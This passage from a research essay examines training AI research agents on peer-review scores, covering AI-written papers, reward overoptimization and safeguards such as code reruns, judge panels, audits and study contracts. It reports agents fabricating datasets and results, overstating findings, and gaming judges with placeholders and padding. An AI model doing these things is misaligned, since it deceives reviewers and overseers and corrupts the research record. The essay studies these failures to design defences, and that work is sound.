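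Some of the improvement is probably real, because newer models are much better at writing code. To find out how much, Lu and colleagues could have one model rewrite all the papers in the same style before scoring them. They could also ask programmers to check the code behind early and late papers for errors like the overlap, without telling the programmers which model wrote the code.

### Zochi, Carl and a conference for AI authors

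Zochi, an AI system built by the company Intology, got a paper into a much more selective venue, the main program of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The meeting is a leading conference on language processing, and its main program accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions, or about 20% (ACL, 2025). According to Intology's announcement, *Zochi publishes a paper*, the meta-review score placed the paper in the top 8.2% of submissions.

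People helped Zochi in ways that could have affected the outcome, although the announcement describes it as having passed peer review "independently". They chose the general topic, made the figures, fixed minor errors and wrote the replies to the reviewers. They also checked all the results and code before submission, which could have removed mistakes that reviewers would have caught. Intology submitted only this paper because it considered the work valuable enough to publish. The acceptance therefore doesn't show how good Zochi's papers usually are.

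Autoscience Institute's system, Carl, had three of four papers accepted at ICLR 2025 workshops, with varying amounts of human input. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that reviewers didn't know an AI had written them. Sakana AI's announcement describes what appear to be some of the same papers, without naming Carl. It reports that people wrote the related-work sections and polished the language, and that the reviewers on average recommended rejection. The organizers still accepted the papers because they had designed that track to be inclusive. Sakana AI is a competitor, but it cites the other group's technical report for this. Autoscience later announced that another workshop had accepted a full-length paper by Carl. *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically* (Buntz, 2025) reports that, according to the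 company, people edited only that paper's citations and formatting.

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required AI systems to do most of the work, enough to count as something like the lead author (Smithsonian Magazine, *A new conference presented scientific papers written and reviewed by AI*). Three LLM reviewers scored each complete submission, and human experts then assessed the 79 highest-scoring papers. There was one round of review, with no replies from authors. The conference accepted 48 of 314 papers (Science News, *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science*, 2025).

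That is an acceptance rate of 15%, lower than ACL's, but the papers competed only with other AI-written papers. The human experts never saw the papers that the LLM reviewers scored low, so the number of good papers the LLM reviewers missed is unknown.

### What an acceptance establishes

When a paper passes review, a few specialists have found it relevant, readable and plausible enough for that venue. To judge the system that wrote it, readers also need to know how many papers the developer submitted. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that generating papers is cheap, so a developer could submit many and report only the successes. If each paper had a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted ten would have an 89% chance of at least one acceptance.

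Acceptance at ACL, as at NeurIPS, doesn't guarantee that the papers cited exist. ACL (2026) found citations to nonexistent literature in over 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference. Reviewers had caught many other such papers earlier, but these were found only in the final checks before publication. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) identified about 300 papers with invented references at ACL and two related conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them from the most recent conference. People probably wrote or supervised most of these papers, so the problem isn't limited to autonomous systems.

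Reviewers also generally have to trust that the authors ran the experiments as described. Undark describes a test by Nihar Shah and colleagues, who gave two AI research systems a dataset with deliberate errors that made near-perfect accuracy impossible. The second version of the AI Scientist, which wrote the workshop papers, reported 95% and sometimes 100% accuracy. Both systems seem to have sometimes made up a dataset, analyzed it instead, and stated in the paper that they had used the original.

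### Graded by people who know the question

Kirgis and colleagues instead had AI-written papers graded by researchers who had spent months on the same questions. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet published, and gave each question to an AI agent, which couldn't look up the answer. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

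One question was whether developers can measure and control a language model's personality by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days each, with $3,000 for using the model and a separate budget for experiments.

| | Personality | Detecting lost accuracy |
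|---|---|---|
| Quality (1 to 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (1 to 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1 to 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1 to 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (1 to 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Grader's confidence (1 to 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened only for problems such as a bug in the agent software. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

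The agents mainly failed at deciding what to do next. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Its grader called this "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw many of the same failures.

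Two papers are a small sample, and the graders weren't neutral. They were coauthors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The study would be more convincing if the same graders had also scored a human researcher's six-day attempt at each question. Anthropic had limited its strongest model's abilities in AI research, so the agents used a different model.

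The study doesn't show that these graders caught more than ordinary reviewers would have. Both papers were hard to follow, and both exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, for which the conference would have rejected them without review. Sending the same papers to the original authors and to a normal committee would give a proper comparison.

The agents also used AI reviews. A reviewing agent that saw only the finished PDF never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It was milder than the experts, though, and mostly gave a "weak reject". It raised many of the experts' main objections but listed them among minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the research. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

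Kirgis and colleagues think a reliable AI reviewer could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning, and they find the repeated rejections somewhat promising. But they acknowledge that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

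## What would training an agent on review scores select for?

Training on review scores makes an agent write more papers like the ones that scored well. How much its research improves depends on why those papers scored well.

### Quality, polish and luck

Suppose that a paper's score is the sum of three parts:

S = Q + P + E

Q is the true quality of the research. P, or polish, is everything that pleases the judge without making the research better, such as bolder wording or a citation of the reviewer's own work. E is noise, which changes from one review to the next. (P is the shared bias in the earlier formula for judges' scores, restricted to features that an author can change.)

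An agent writes 100 papers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If the three parts are independent and each follows a bell curve, the winning score will be about 2.51 standard deviations above the agent's average, because that is how far the largest of 100 random draws tends to lie from the middle. Each part's share of this lead equals its share of the variance. The expected gain in quality is therefore

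2.51 × SD(S) × Var(Q)/Var(S) = 2.51 × Var(Q)/SD(S)

If quality has a variance of 1, polish 0.5 and noise 1, the score S has a variance of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.58. The highest-scoring paper is then 1.59 standard deviations better in quality than the agent's average paper. A perfect judge would have picked a paper 2.51 standard deviations better.

An agent can vary its polish much more easily than its quality, so the second row below raises Var(P) to 4. The third row also removes all the noise.

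| Variances of Q, P and E | Lead in score | Gain in quality | Gain in polish | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 1 | 3.96 | 1.59 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| 1, 4, 1 | 6.14 | 1.02 | 4.09 | 1.02 |
| 1, 4, 0 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 | 0 |

With the extra polish, the winning score is much higher but the gain in quality is about a third smaller. A developer who watched only the scores would think the results had improved.

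Averaging many independent judges removes the noise, E, and leaves the polish, P. In this example, that raises the gain in quality only from 1.02 to 1.12. If the developer could remove the polish and keep the noise, the gain would be 1.77. Extra reviewers raise the gain more at a conference, where polish varies less. With Var(P) at 0.5, removing the noise would raise the gain from 1.59 to 2.05.

These variances are only illustrative, since Cortes and Lawrence's breakdown of NeurIPS scores doesn't separate quality from polish.

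### What the formula leaves out

Quality and polish may be correlated. Careful researchers may also write clearly, in which case selecting for polish brings some quality with it. But time spent on polish is time not spent on checking results, and an exaggerated claim makes a paper both more appealing and less accurate. With a correlation, the gain in quality becomes

2.51 × (Var(Q) + Cov(Q, P)) / SD(S)

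In the second row of the table, a correlation of 0.5 would raise the gain from 1.02 to 1.77. A correlation of −0.5 would reduce the gain to zero, and a more negative correlation would make the highest-scoring paper worse, on average, than a random one.

The formula also describes choosing among papers the agent already writes, whereas training changes what it writes next. The agent can't learn luck, so E slows training but doesn't accumulate over rounds as gains in quality and polish do. If the variance of quality stayed at 1 and that of polish at 4, each round would add four times as much polish as quality.

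Training can also spread tricks that are too rare to matter when picking the best paper from a single batch. If one paper in 10,000 contains an instruction to the reviewer, a batch of 100 will usually not include one. A long training run may produce several, and each one that succeeds makes the trick more common.

### When more optimization makes things worse

Experiments have shown that harder selection can lower quality. In overoptimization, the proxy keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. The formula never predicts a fall in quality as long as quality and polish are independent.

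The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings were too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a language model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimized a third model's answers against a proxy and found that the gold score rose at first and later fell.

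For picking the best of n answers, the gold score followed

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. (More exactly, d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was d × (α − β × log d), which also rises and then falls.

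Larger proxy models and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 labeled pairs, the proxies did little better than guessing. Adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model worked much like stopping training early, and it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that model.

Gao and colleagues also give the quality-plus-noise formula used above, and point out that it can't explain a fall. Either the errors didn't follow the assumed distributions, or the fall had another cause. One possibility is that, among the answers with the most extreme proxy scores, changes that raise the score also lower quality.

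These experiments used GPT-3 models and short answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) took the same approach with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve based on √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, fit well across proxy sizes, noise levels and optimization methods. √(log M) is only about 40% larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600, so each further gain on this curve takes far more data.

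In both cases, the "truth" was another model's score. Research papers have no gold model, so a developer wouldn't know where the peak was.

### Agents trained on a judge's scores

*CycleResearcher*, the paper-writing model that made up its experimental results, comes closest to an agent trained on review scores. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from its own reviewing model only slightly, from 5.12 to 5.36. The score rose much more, to 7.02, when Weng and colleagues had it write 100 papers and selected the best. That is far above the 5.69 that the same reviewing model gave to accepted human papers.

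Three specialists in language processing then reviewed anonymized papers chosen in this way and gave them an average score of 4.8. That is below the ICLR 2024 averages of 5.5 for all submissions and 6.4 for accepted papers, although the reviewing model had rated these papers well above accepted ones.

The comparison isn't exact, because different people scored the ICLR papers and may have been more generous. The specialists also didn't rate any unselected *CycleResearcher* papers, so selection may have improved the papers somewhat, but the specialists' scores don't support a rating anywhere near the reviewing model's. Weng and colleagues warn that their agent could exploit the reviewing model, for instance by focusing on superficial features of the writing.

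Training on ideas instead of papers has gone better. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to propose methods for answering research questions. A judge compared each proposal with the method of an accepted ICLR or NeurIPS paper that had answered the same question. The reward was 1 if the proposal matched the core of that method, and 0 otherwise.

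They tried more than fifty prompts for the judge because the model kept exploiting them. Some of its proposals were extremely long, and others were vague or very specific but irrelevant. In one case, the model wrote a placeholder such as "... the answer part ..." where the idea should have been. While reasoning, the judge filled in the missing idea from the abstract it had been given, then rewarded the proposal for matching that abstract.

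The final judge was a small committee of language-model agents. On 177 proposals labeled by experts, it rewarded none of the bad matches and only 30% of the good ones. It therefore gave at most 53 rewards, so the true share of its rewards that go to bad matches could still be about 6%. The proposals also came from existing training runs, so the test doesn't measure how the judge would handle a trick that a later model discovers.

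Human experts did confirm an improvement here. They used a 1-to-5 scale to rate anonymized proposals for 30 open questions from PhD candidates.

| | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 2.83 | 3.43 |
| Effectiveness | 2.93 | 3.38 |
| Feasibility | 3.29 | 3.13 |

The trained model had an advantage because it made ten proposals per question and submitted the one it picked as most novel, while the untrained model apparently made one. Training also depended on a reference answer for every question, which a reviewer of new research doesn't have.

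*DeepInnovator* (2026) tries to prevent such tricks by using one model to comment on ideas and a separate model to reward them, so the agent gains nothing by repeating phrases that the commenting model favors. The agent can still learn to satisfy the rewarding model's preferences.

### Papers revised again and again

Other studies have an agent repeatedly revise a paper in response to an LLM reviewer, without updating the agent's weights. This optimizes less strongly against the reviewer than training does, but it shows where the score gains come from. *AppliedScientist*, described earlier, changed code and experiments as well as text. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) allowed only cosmetic edits in its main test, which ran for ten rounds on 984 papers. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) had an agent revise the text of low-scoring papers for up to six rounds. Wang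 and colleagues describe a study by Yang and colleagues (2026) that repeatedly changed the presentation while holding all the evidence fixed.

| Study | Change in the LLM reviewers' scores | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Vats and colleagues | +1.16 points out of 10 | A second AI reviewer: +0.65 |
| Yang and colleagues | +1.21 out of 10 | None needed for the evidence, which didn't change |
| Hatzel and colleagues | 36% of scores rose, 22% fell | None |
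| Li, Gu and colleagues | +0.26 to +0.30 out of 10 for human-written papers after one revision | People checked whether the agent had fixed the problems |

In the first two rows, an agent that ran new experiments and an attack that changed only the presentation each raised scores by about 1.2 points. The papers, reviewers and methods differ, but a rise of that size clearly isn't enough to tell which kind of revision produced it.

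A second AI reviewer confirmed 56% of the gain that Vats and colleagues measured, but that alone isn't evidence that *AppliedScientist*'s papers improved. When Kaneko only reworded abstracts, between a third and three fifths of the gain still carried over to other reviewers.

Both figures from Vats and colleagues are also somewhat too high, because they are based on each paper's highest-scoring revision. If repeated scores for an unchanged paper varied with a standard deviation of half a point, the highest of five would be about 0.6 points above their average. Luck can't explain the whole increase, because scores rose much less when the agent worked from a fixed prompt.

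Hatzel and colleagues scored the unedited papers again to measure how much scores change by chance. On the second scoring, 27% of the scores rose and 28% fell. The cosmetic edits therefore raised scores on balance, but many of the individual increases would have happened without them. One model (Qwen3.6-35B) wrote the reviews, made the edits and checked them, so the result may not apply to other judges.

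In another test, the editing model was allowed to invent evidence if that would get the paper accepted, but scores rose less than with cosmetic edits alone. The model hardly used this permission and mostly added to the methods. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that its safety training discouraged fabrication, or that the additions contradicted other parts of the paper. Reinforcement learning could weaken the model's reluctance to fabricate if invented results scored well.

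Li, Gu and colleagues provide the only human check in the table. They compared reviews of 22 papers before and after revision and found 230 complaints that had disappeared. Rewriting could not have fixed 56 of these, because they called for things like new baselines or models. Annotators judged that the revision had fixed 81 of the other 174, or about 35% of all the complaints that disappeared. The rest may have disappeared because a fresh review happened to raise other points, or because the new wording made the weakness harder to see.

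In the same study, three LLM reviewers scored papers written by a language model 0.14 to 0.33 points higher than human papers on the same topics. Li, Gu and colleagues took the 15 pairs where the LLM-written paper had the largest advantage and showed them to people who didn't know who had written each paper. These readers preferred the human paper in 57% of judgments and the LLM-written one in 33%. Pairs chosen for the largest gap will include many of the LLM reviewers' worst mistakes, so this result is weak evidence about typical papers. It still matters for training, which responds most strongly to the papers with the most extreme scores.

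Repeated rewriting may stop raising scores much fairly soon. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), most of the increase came by the second round, and its size depended on which models did the rewriting and reviewing. Papers with first scores of 1 to 3 gained 1.42 points on average, while those with first scores of 8 to 10 lost 0.88. Some of this difference is probably regression to the mean, because the effect depended much less on human reviewers' ratings of the paper. Training could go further than rewriting, since the agent can also change its topics, experiments and results.

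### The same selection among scientists

Selecting on a proxy can lower the quality of research even if nobody tries to cheat. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated competing labs. Labs that put more effort into each study had fewer false positives but completed fewer studies. Labs succeeded by publishing, and positive results were easier to publish. Other labs copied the successful labs' methods, and students from successful labs were more likely to start their own.

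Over many simulated generations, effort fell and the share of false findings rose. Careless labs published more, so their habits spread even though no scientist had decided to do worse work. Replicating some of the studies slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

An agent trained on review scores doesn't need to intend to do sloppy work either. If a sloppy analysis more often gives a publishable result and reviewers don't notice, training will reinforce it. This could happen much faster than in science, where a generation of researchers takes years. Science has some protection because a researcher's reputation may suffer if a result later fails, but an agent rewarded as soon as the review arrives faces no comparable penalty.

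### What the agent would probably produce

For the four outcomes below, researchers have measured what LLM reviewers reward and what current agents and rewriting tools do. The claim that training on review scores would strengthen these habits is mostly an inference.

Agents already overclaim in their research write-ups. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated these results. Epoch AI could tell because it had the human method's result for comparison, which a reviewer of new research wouldn't have.

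*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* found that changing how a paper framed its evidence and its novelty had the largest and most consistent effects on scores. We can fairly safely infer that training on review scores would increase overclaiming. If an agent sometimes describes a 2% result modestly and sometimes as a promising advance, and the second description scores higher, training will make it use that description more often.

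An agent trained on review scores may learn to prefer safe topics. This is an inference from a preference measured in LLM reviewers. Li, Gu and colleagues matched papers about risks and limitations with papers that proposed new methods and had received the same human scores. The first group included studies of model failures, audits for bias, and research on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Three LLM reviewers scored these papers 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than their matches, a larger difference than reinforcement learning made to *CycleResearcher*'s score. Repeated revision didn't reliably help, and GPT-5.5's average for such papers fell from 5.00 to 4.75 over the rounds of revision.

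Whether an agent learns to avoid these topics depends on who chooses them. If the developer assigns the topic, every attempt in the group has the same disadvantage, and the training algorithm subtracts it. If the agent chooses, papers that propose methods will outscore papers that expose failures, and the agent will learn to write fewer papers about failures. This would be especially harmful in alignment research, where finding failures is much of the work.

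The agent might instead learn to discuss risks in a positive tone. Human-written papers tended to score lower when their abstracts had more negative keywords, but LLM-written papers scored higher, and their tone stayed positive however many of these words they used. These are only correlations, so tone may not have caused the difference.

Uniform style is the best measured of the four, because researchers observed it as a result of optimization. In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, a single rewrite made the papers more uniform. AI reviews of the rewritten papers also became slightly more alike, with average similarity rising from 0.882 to 0.891. Li, Gu and colleagues found that the more of a human-written paper a language model polished, the closer the paper's style came to that of LLM-written papers and the higher the paper scored. Any estimate of how far this would go over thousands of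 training steps is an inference.

The claim that training would select for errors hidden where judges don't look is mainly an inference, though researchers have measured some of what judges miss. Wang and colleagues summarize a test by Dycke and Gurevych, who made 391 edits to accepted papers that broke the support for a scientific claim and 540 edits that left the support intact. The automated reviewers' scores showed no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of edits. An agent trained on those scores would have no reason to prefer a sound argument to a broken one.

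This fits Bowkis and colleagues' argument that errors will survive mostly where reviewers are least likely to notice them. Reviewers deduct points only for errors they notice, so training selects only against papers with those errors, even if the agent never deliberately hides anything. Errors per paper could fall while the share of them that reviewers can detect falls even faster, so a clean review would become weaker evidence that a paper is sound.

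### The case for training on reviews anyway

Training on review scores could still improve an agent's research, particularly at first. Human committees agree much more on which papers are bad than on which are outstanding, so their scores are most informative while an agent still makes obvious mistakes. An early agent may have a lot to learn from any competent reviewer, such as the need to compare its method with a strong alternative.

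Many papers are rejected for problems with execution, such as weak evidence or missing comparisons. When Vats and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify the criticisms of 500 rejected ICLR papers, it attributed 48% of the rejections to execution, 35% to the idea and 17% to both. *AppliedScientist* resolved most of the execution problems its reviewer raised.

The agent couldn't overcome objections to the idea with words alone. At the end, 17 remained, and 14 of those cited specific earlier papers. Vats and colleagues checked all 23 cited papers and found that they existed and supported the objections. A reviewer that searches the literature can therefore withhold a reward for some kinds of false claims of novelty.

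Some polish is also worth having, because clear papers are easier to check and build on. Wang and colleagues report that experts often preferred papers after *APRES* had revised their presentation without changing the scientific content. In these cases, part of the formula's P term belongs in Q.

The formula also gives some support to this case, because the expected gain in quality stays positive however large Var(P) becomes, unless polish and quality conflict. Gao and colleagues' curves rise before they fall, so limited training could help even with a flawed judge, but a developer would need another measure of quality to know when to stop.

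All this depends on the agent having to do the research. Wang and colleagues describe a test by Luo and colleagues (2026) in which agents revised 12 ICLR papers in response to reviews and could write code and run experiments. The revisions fell well short of the human authors' final versions, and some contained incomplete experiments or fabricated results. The *BadScientist* experiment suggests that LLM reviewers may well reward such fabrications.

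A direct test would train one agent on review scores while requiring it to run its experiments, then give specialists a mix of papers it wrote before and after training. The specialists would need the code and logs, and shouldn't know which papers were written before training. In Weng and colleagues' study, specialists saw only papers written after training, and the agent had made up the results in those papers.

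## Which safeguards make such a reward harder to exploit?

An agent trained on review scores can exploit whatever its judge fails to check. Most safeguards therefore give the judge better evidence or have someone else check the judge. Filters against hidden instructions help, but they don't protect against ordinary persuasive writing. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes defenses designed for peer review as still limited.

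### Running the code

A reviewer that reruns an experiment can catch invented results, which LLM reviewers often accept when they see only the manuscript. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this.

1. A language model lists the paper's claims.
2. Separate agents check the claims against earlier papers, the derivations, the code and the design of the experiments.
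3. If only a run can settle a claim, another agent runs the authors' code. It may repair a file path or a missing library, but it may not change the experiment. The result counts only if it uses the same data, metric and model as the claim.
4. A program applies fixed rules to label each claim supported, flawed, questioned or unverified.

One of the 300 test papers described a system that generates city scenes from text. FactReview ran the system with requests for a "university campus" and then an "industrial district", and both times the code passed the same description to the program that draws the scene.

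Overall, FactReview labeled 6.8% of the flawed or questionable claims as supported, compared with 15.3% for Codex, a general coding agent given the same instructions. The annotators started from claims that FactReview's own software had extracted, which may have helped it. Running code explains little of FactReview's advantage. Only 28 papers had code, and FactReview got valid evidence from running it for just 8. Without running code, FactReview's error rate on the 28 papers rose from 6.5% to 8.0%.

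Missing files and software that wouldn't run caused most of the trouble. A developer training an agent can avoid much of this, because the agent works on the developer's machines and must hand over working code to get a reward. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (Chen, 2026) proposes a similar rule for conferences, which would build and run each submission's code themselves.

Access to records of the work also helps, as the audit described earlier showed. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports a similar gain when a language model checked AI-written research. The model's accuracy rose from 51% with only the paper to 74% with the logs and code.

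Rerunning an experiment also reproduces its mistakes. The AI Scientist's workshop paper would probably have passed a rerun, since its code would have produced similar accuracy on the same overlapping data. The logs must also come from a system that the agent can't edit. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that research agents can control the experiments, the scoring and the report, which leaves reviewers judging the agent's own account.

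FactReview cost an average of $14.40 per paper with a completed experiment. An ordinary AI review cost 5.8 cents in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), about 250 times less.

### Looking for errors

A model trained to imitate human reviews may learn to overlook the same flaws that people do. *PaperCritic* (2026) instead trains a reviewer to judge whether a paper is sound, and compares it with reviewers trained to write reviews that resemble human ones or are preferred to them. The training reward still comes from other language models, so the reviewer could learn to exploit those models, and the agent it rewards could then learn to exploit the reviewer.

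Tools that look for errors already seem useful to authors. Before the ICML 2026 deadline, Google's Paper Assistant Tool gave private feedback on about 4,500 papers. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports 869 survey responses. Among respondents whose papers included theory, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix. Among those whose papers included experiments, 31% ran new ones because of the feedback. Respondents chose to use the tool and to answer the survey, and Google researchers helped write the report.

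When a reviewer reports an error that doesn't exist, authors can ignore the report, but an agent trained on the review loses points. The error-detection rates described earlier also vary too much for a developer to trust a reviewer without testing it first. If every reported error lowers the reward, the agent can score well by making fewer checkable claims, so the reward would also have to give credit for claims that pass a check.

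A judge should also have to point to its evidence. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained against a list of criteria increasingly just stated that its answers met them, even when the derivation was missing. The answers averaged 0.83 out of 1, but this fell to 0.42 when a judge that had been told about the trick regraded them and had to quote supporting text. Requiring quotations is an easy safeguard to add, but a quoted sentence about an experiment doesn't prove that anyone ran it.

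### Panels of different models

A trick that fools one model may not fool another, so a developer could use a panel. How much this helps depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this with

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors correlated at 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/4.13 = 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

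The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that a panel of independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority opinion of 100 people. Nobody knows whether judges' errors about research papers would be more or less correlated than their errors on these questions.

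Using different models still helps more than using copies of one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. The correlation between judges' errors averaged 0.24 for different models, but was 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges whose training differed only in the random seed. The developer should probably also leave the agent's own model family off the panel, because *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four families it tested favored their own family's writing.

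A panel should combine its reviewers' scores rather than their accept-or-reject votes. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a conference that had accepted less than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly everything, so their votes would hardly separate good papers from bad ones.

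The developer could also use the lowest score on the panel as the reward. A trick would then have to work on every judge, but one judge's misreading could give a good paper a low reward.

### A judge kept out of training

A second judge can reveal overoptimization if its scores never affect the agent's training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions and used GPT-4o-mini to score the answers against written criteria. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, graded a separate set of answers.

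Both judges' scores rose at first. On the medical questions, the held-out judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On the science questions, the held-out score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. A constant difference in strictness between the judges couldn't explain this pattern, because their scores would still rise and fall together.

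The held-out judge costs 20 times as much per token as the training judge. Using it to grade the same number of answers, but only at every twentieth step, roughly doubles the total cost of judging.

Yang and colleagues also tried ignoring a random subset of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on satisfying any single criterion. With about half the criteria left out, the held-out score on the science questions averaged 57.4% late in training, versus 50.4% without this change. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, so the method slowed the exploitation without stopping it.

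A held-out judge can't reveal errors it shares with the training judge. It also becomes less independent each time the developer uses its scores to choose between training runs, because that selects for whatever it happens to score highly. Giving the held-out judge the code and logs, and the training judge only the paper, would make shared errors less likely.

### Random audits by experts

Experts can't read every paper, but they could check a random sample closely and penalize the agent for any problems they find. In theory, rare audits deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. If fabrication gains 1 point and audits catch 4% of fabricated papers, a penalty above 25 points makes fabrication lose points on average.

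This argument fails under group relative policy optimization, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose four of eight papers contain invented results and score one point higher than the other four. Without an audit, each paper with invented results has an advantage A_i of +1, for a total of +4. If an audit catches one of these papers and imposes a huge penalty, that paper gets −2.65 and the other seven papers get about +0.38 each. The total for the four papers with invented results is then only −1.5, and a larger penalty barely changes it, because the standard deviation grows too.

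Audits would have to catch an invented paper in nearly three quarters of the groups to cancel the incentive to fabricate. Auditing one random paper per group would catch one in only half of the groups, even with perfect auditors. A developer could avoid this problem by adding the penalty after the division, so that a larger penalty has a larger effect.

Audits are more affordable when used to measure how often the judge is wrong. If 100 audits early in training find serious flaws in 10% of papers, another 100 later would usually detect a rise to 25%.

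The sample of human-labeled cases used to check a judge has to be new each time. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a small set of cases, but it agreed on 51.9% of the full set.

### Scoring the plan before the results

With a registered report, a journal reviews the plan for a study before the results exist and agrees in principle to publish whatever the results are. A developer could similarly score an agent's plan and then give the reward if the agent carries it out. The agent would gain nothing from a positive result, or from running 20 versions of an experiment and reporting the best.

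*What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) proposes a version of this for research agents, called a study contract. A person approves the question, data, comparisons, measures and list of planned runs, and a program later compares them with what the agent did. If the plan has 24 runs and 20 succeed, the agent must account for all 24, because a reviewer who sees only the 20 results may find nothing wrong.

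The test used eight pairs of study packages, each with one sound package and one with a planted fault. The program caught all eight faults with no false alarms, which isn't surprising because it had a rule written for each fault. The errors made by 18 language-model judges, which didn't have the approved plan, are more informative. At least 16 judges detected each fault that left a contradiction in the package, but only one detected that a required measurement was missing, and only two detected that there was no description of how the data had been split. Without the plan, a judge may be unable to identify what is missing.

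Research plans often need to change, and a strict contract could make agents worse at adapting. Waks and Glocker propose pre-approving rules for changes and labeling anything outside those rules as exploratory, but they have built only part of this.

The method still depends on someone judging the plan, so an agent could learn to write persuasive plans or choose safe questions. It could also run the experiment before writing the plan, unless the developer withholds computing power until the plan is approved.

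### Waiting for replication or use

A developer could withhold part of the reward until an independent team reproduces the result or somebody uses it successfully. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* suggests rewarding research for the uncertainty that tests resolve after publication. The paper doesn't simulate this proposal, and it warns that small, easily tested claims could crowd out difficult but important questions.

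Training may also change the agent so much before a replication finishes that the old paper is a poor guide to what the agent writes by then. The replication's result could still help correct the judge, much as *ReviewGuard* used later citations.

Other agents could shorten the wait by trying to use each result immediately. If an agent claims to have found a better training method, a second agent could apply it to new data within days. This test would work well for methods but poorly for theories or warnings about risk, because nobody can directly apply those to other work.

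### What a proof checker adds

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, and about 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

A Lean proof is much harder to fake than a review score, but a person still has to check which statement it proves. Xena gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because it lets all the numbers be zero. About 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but all of them would have received a reward for having a Lean proof.

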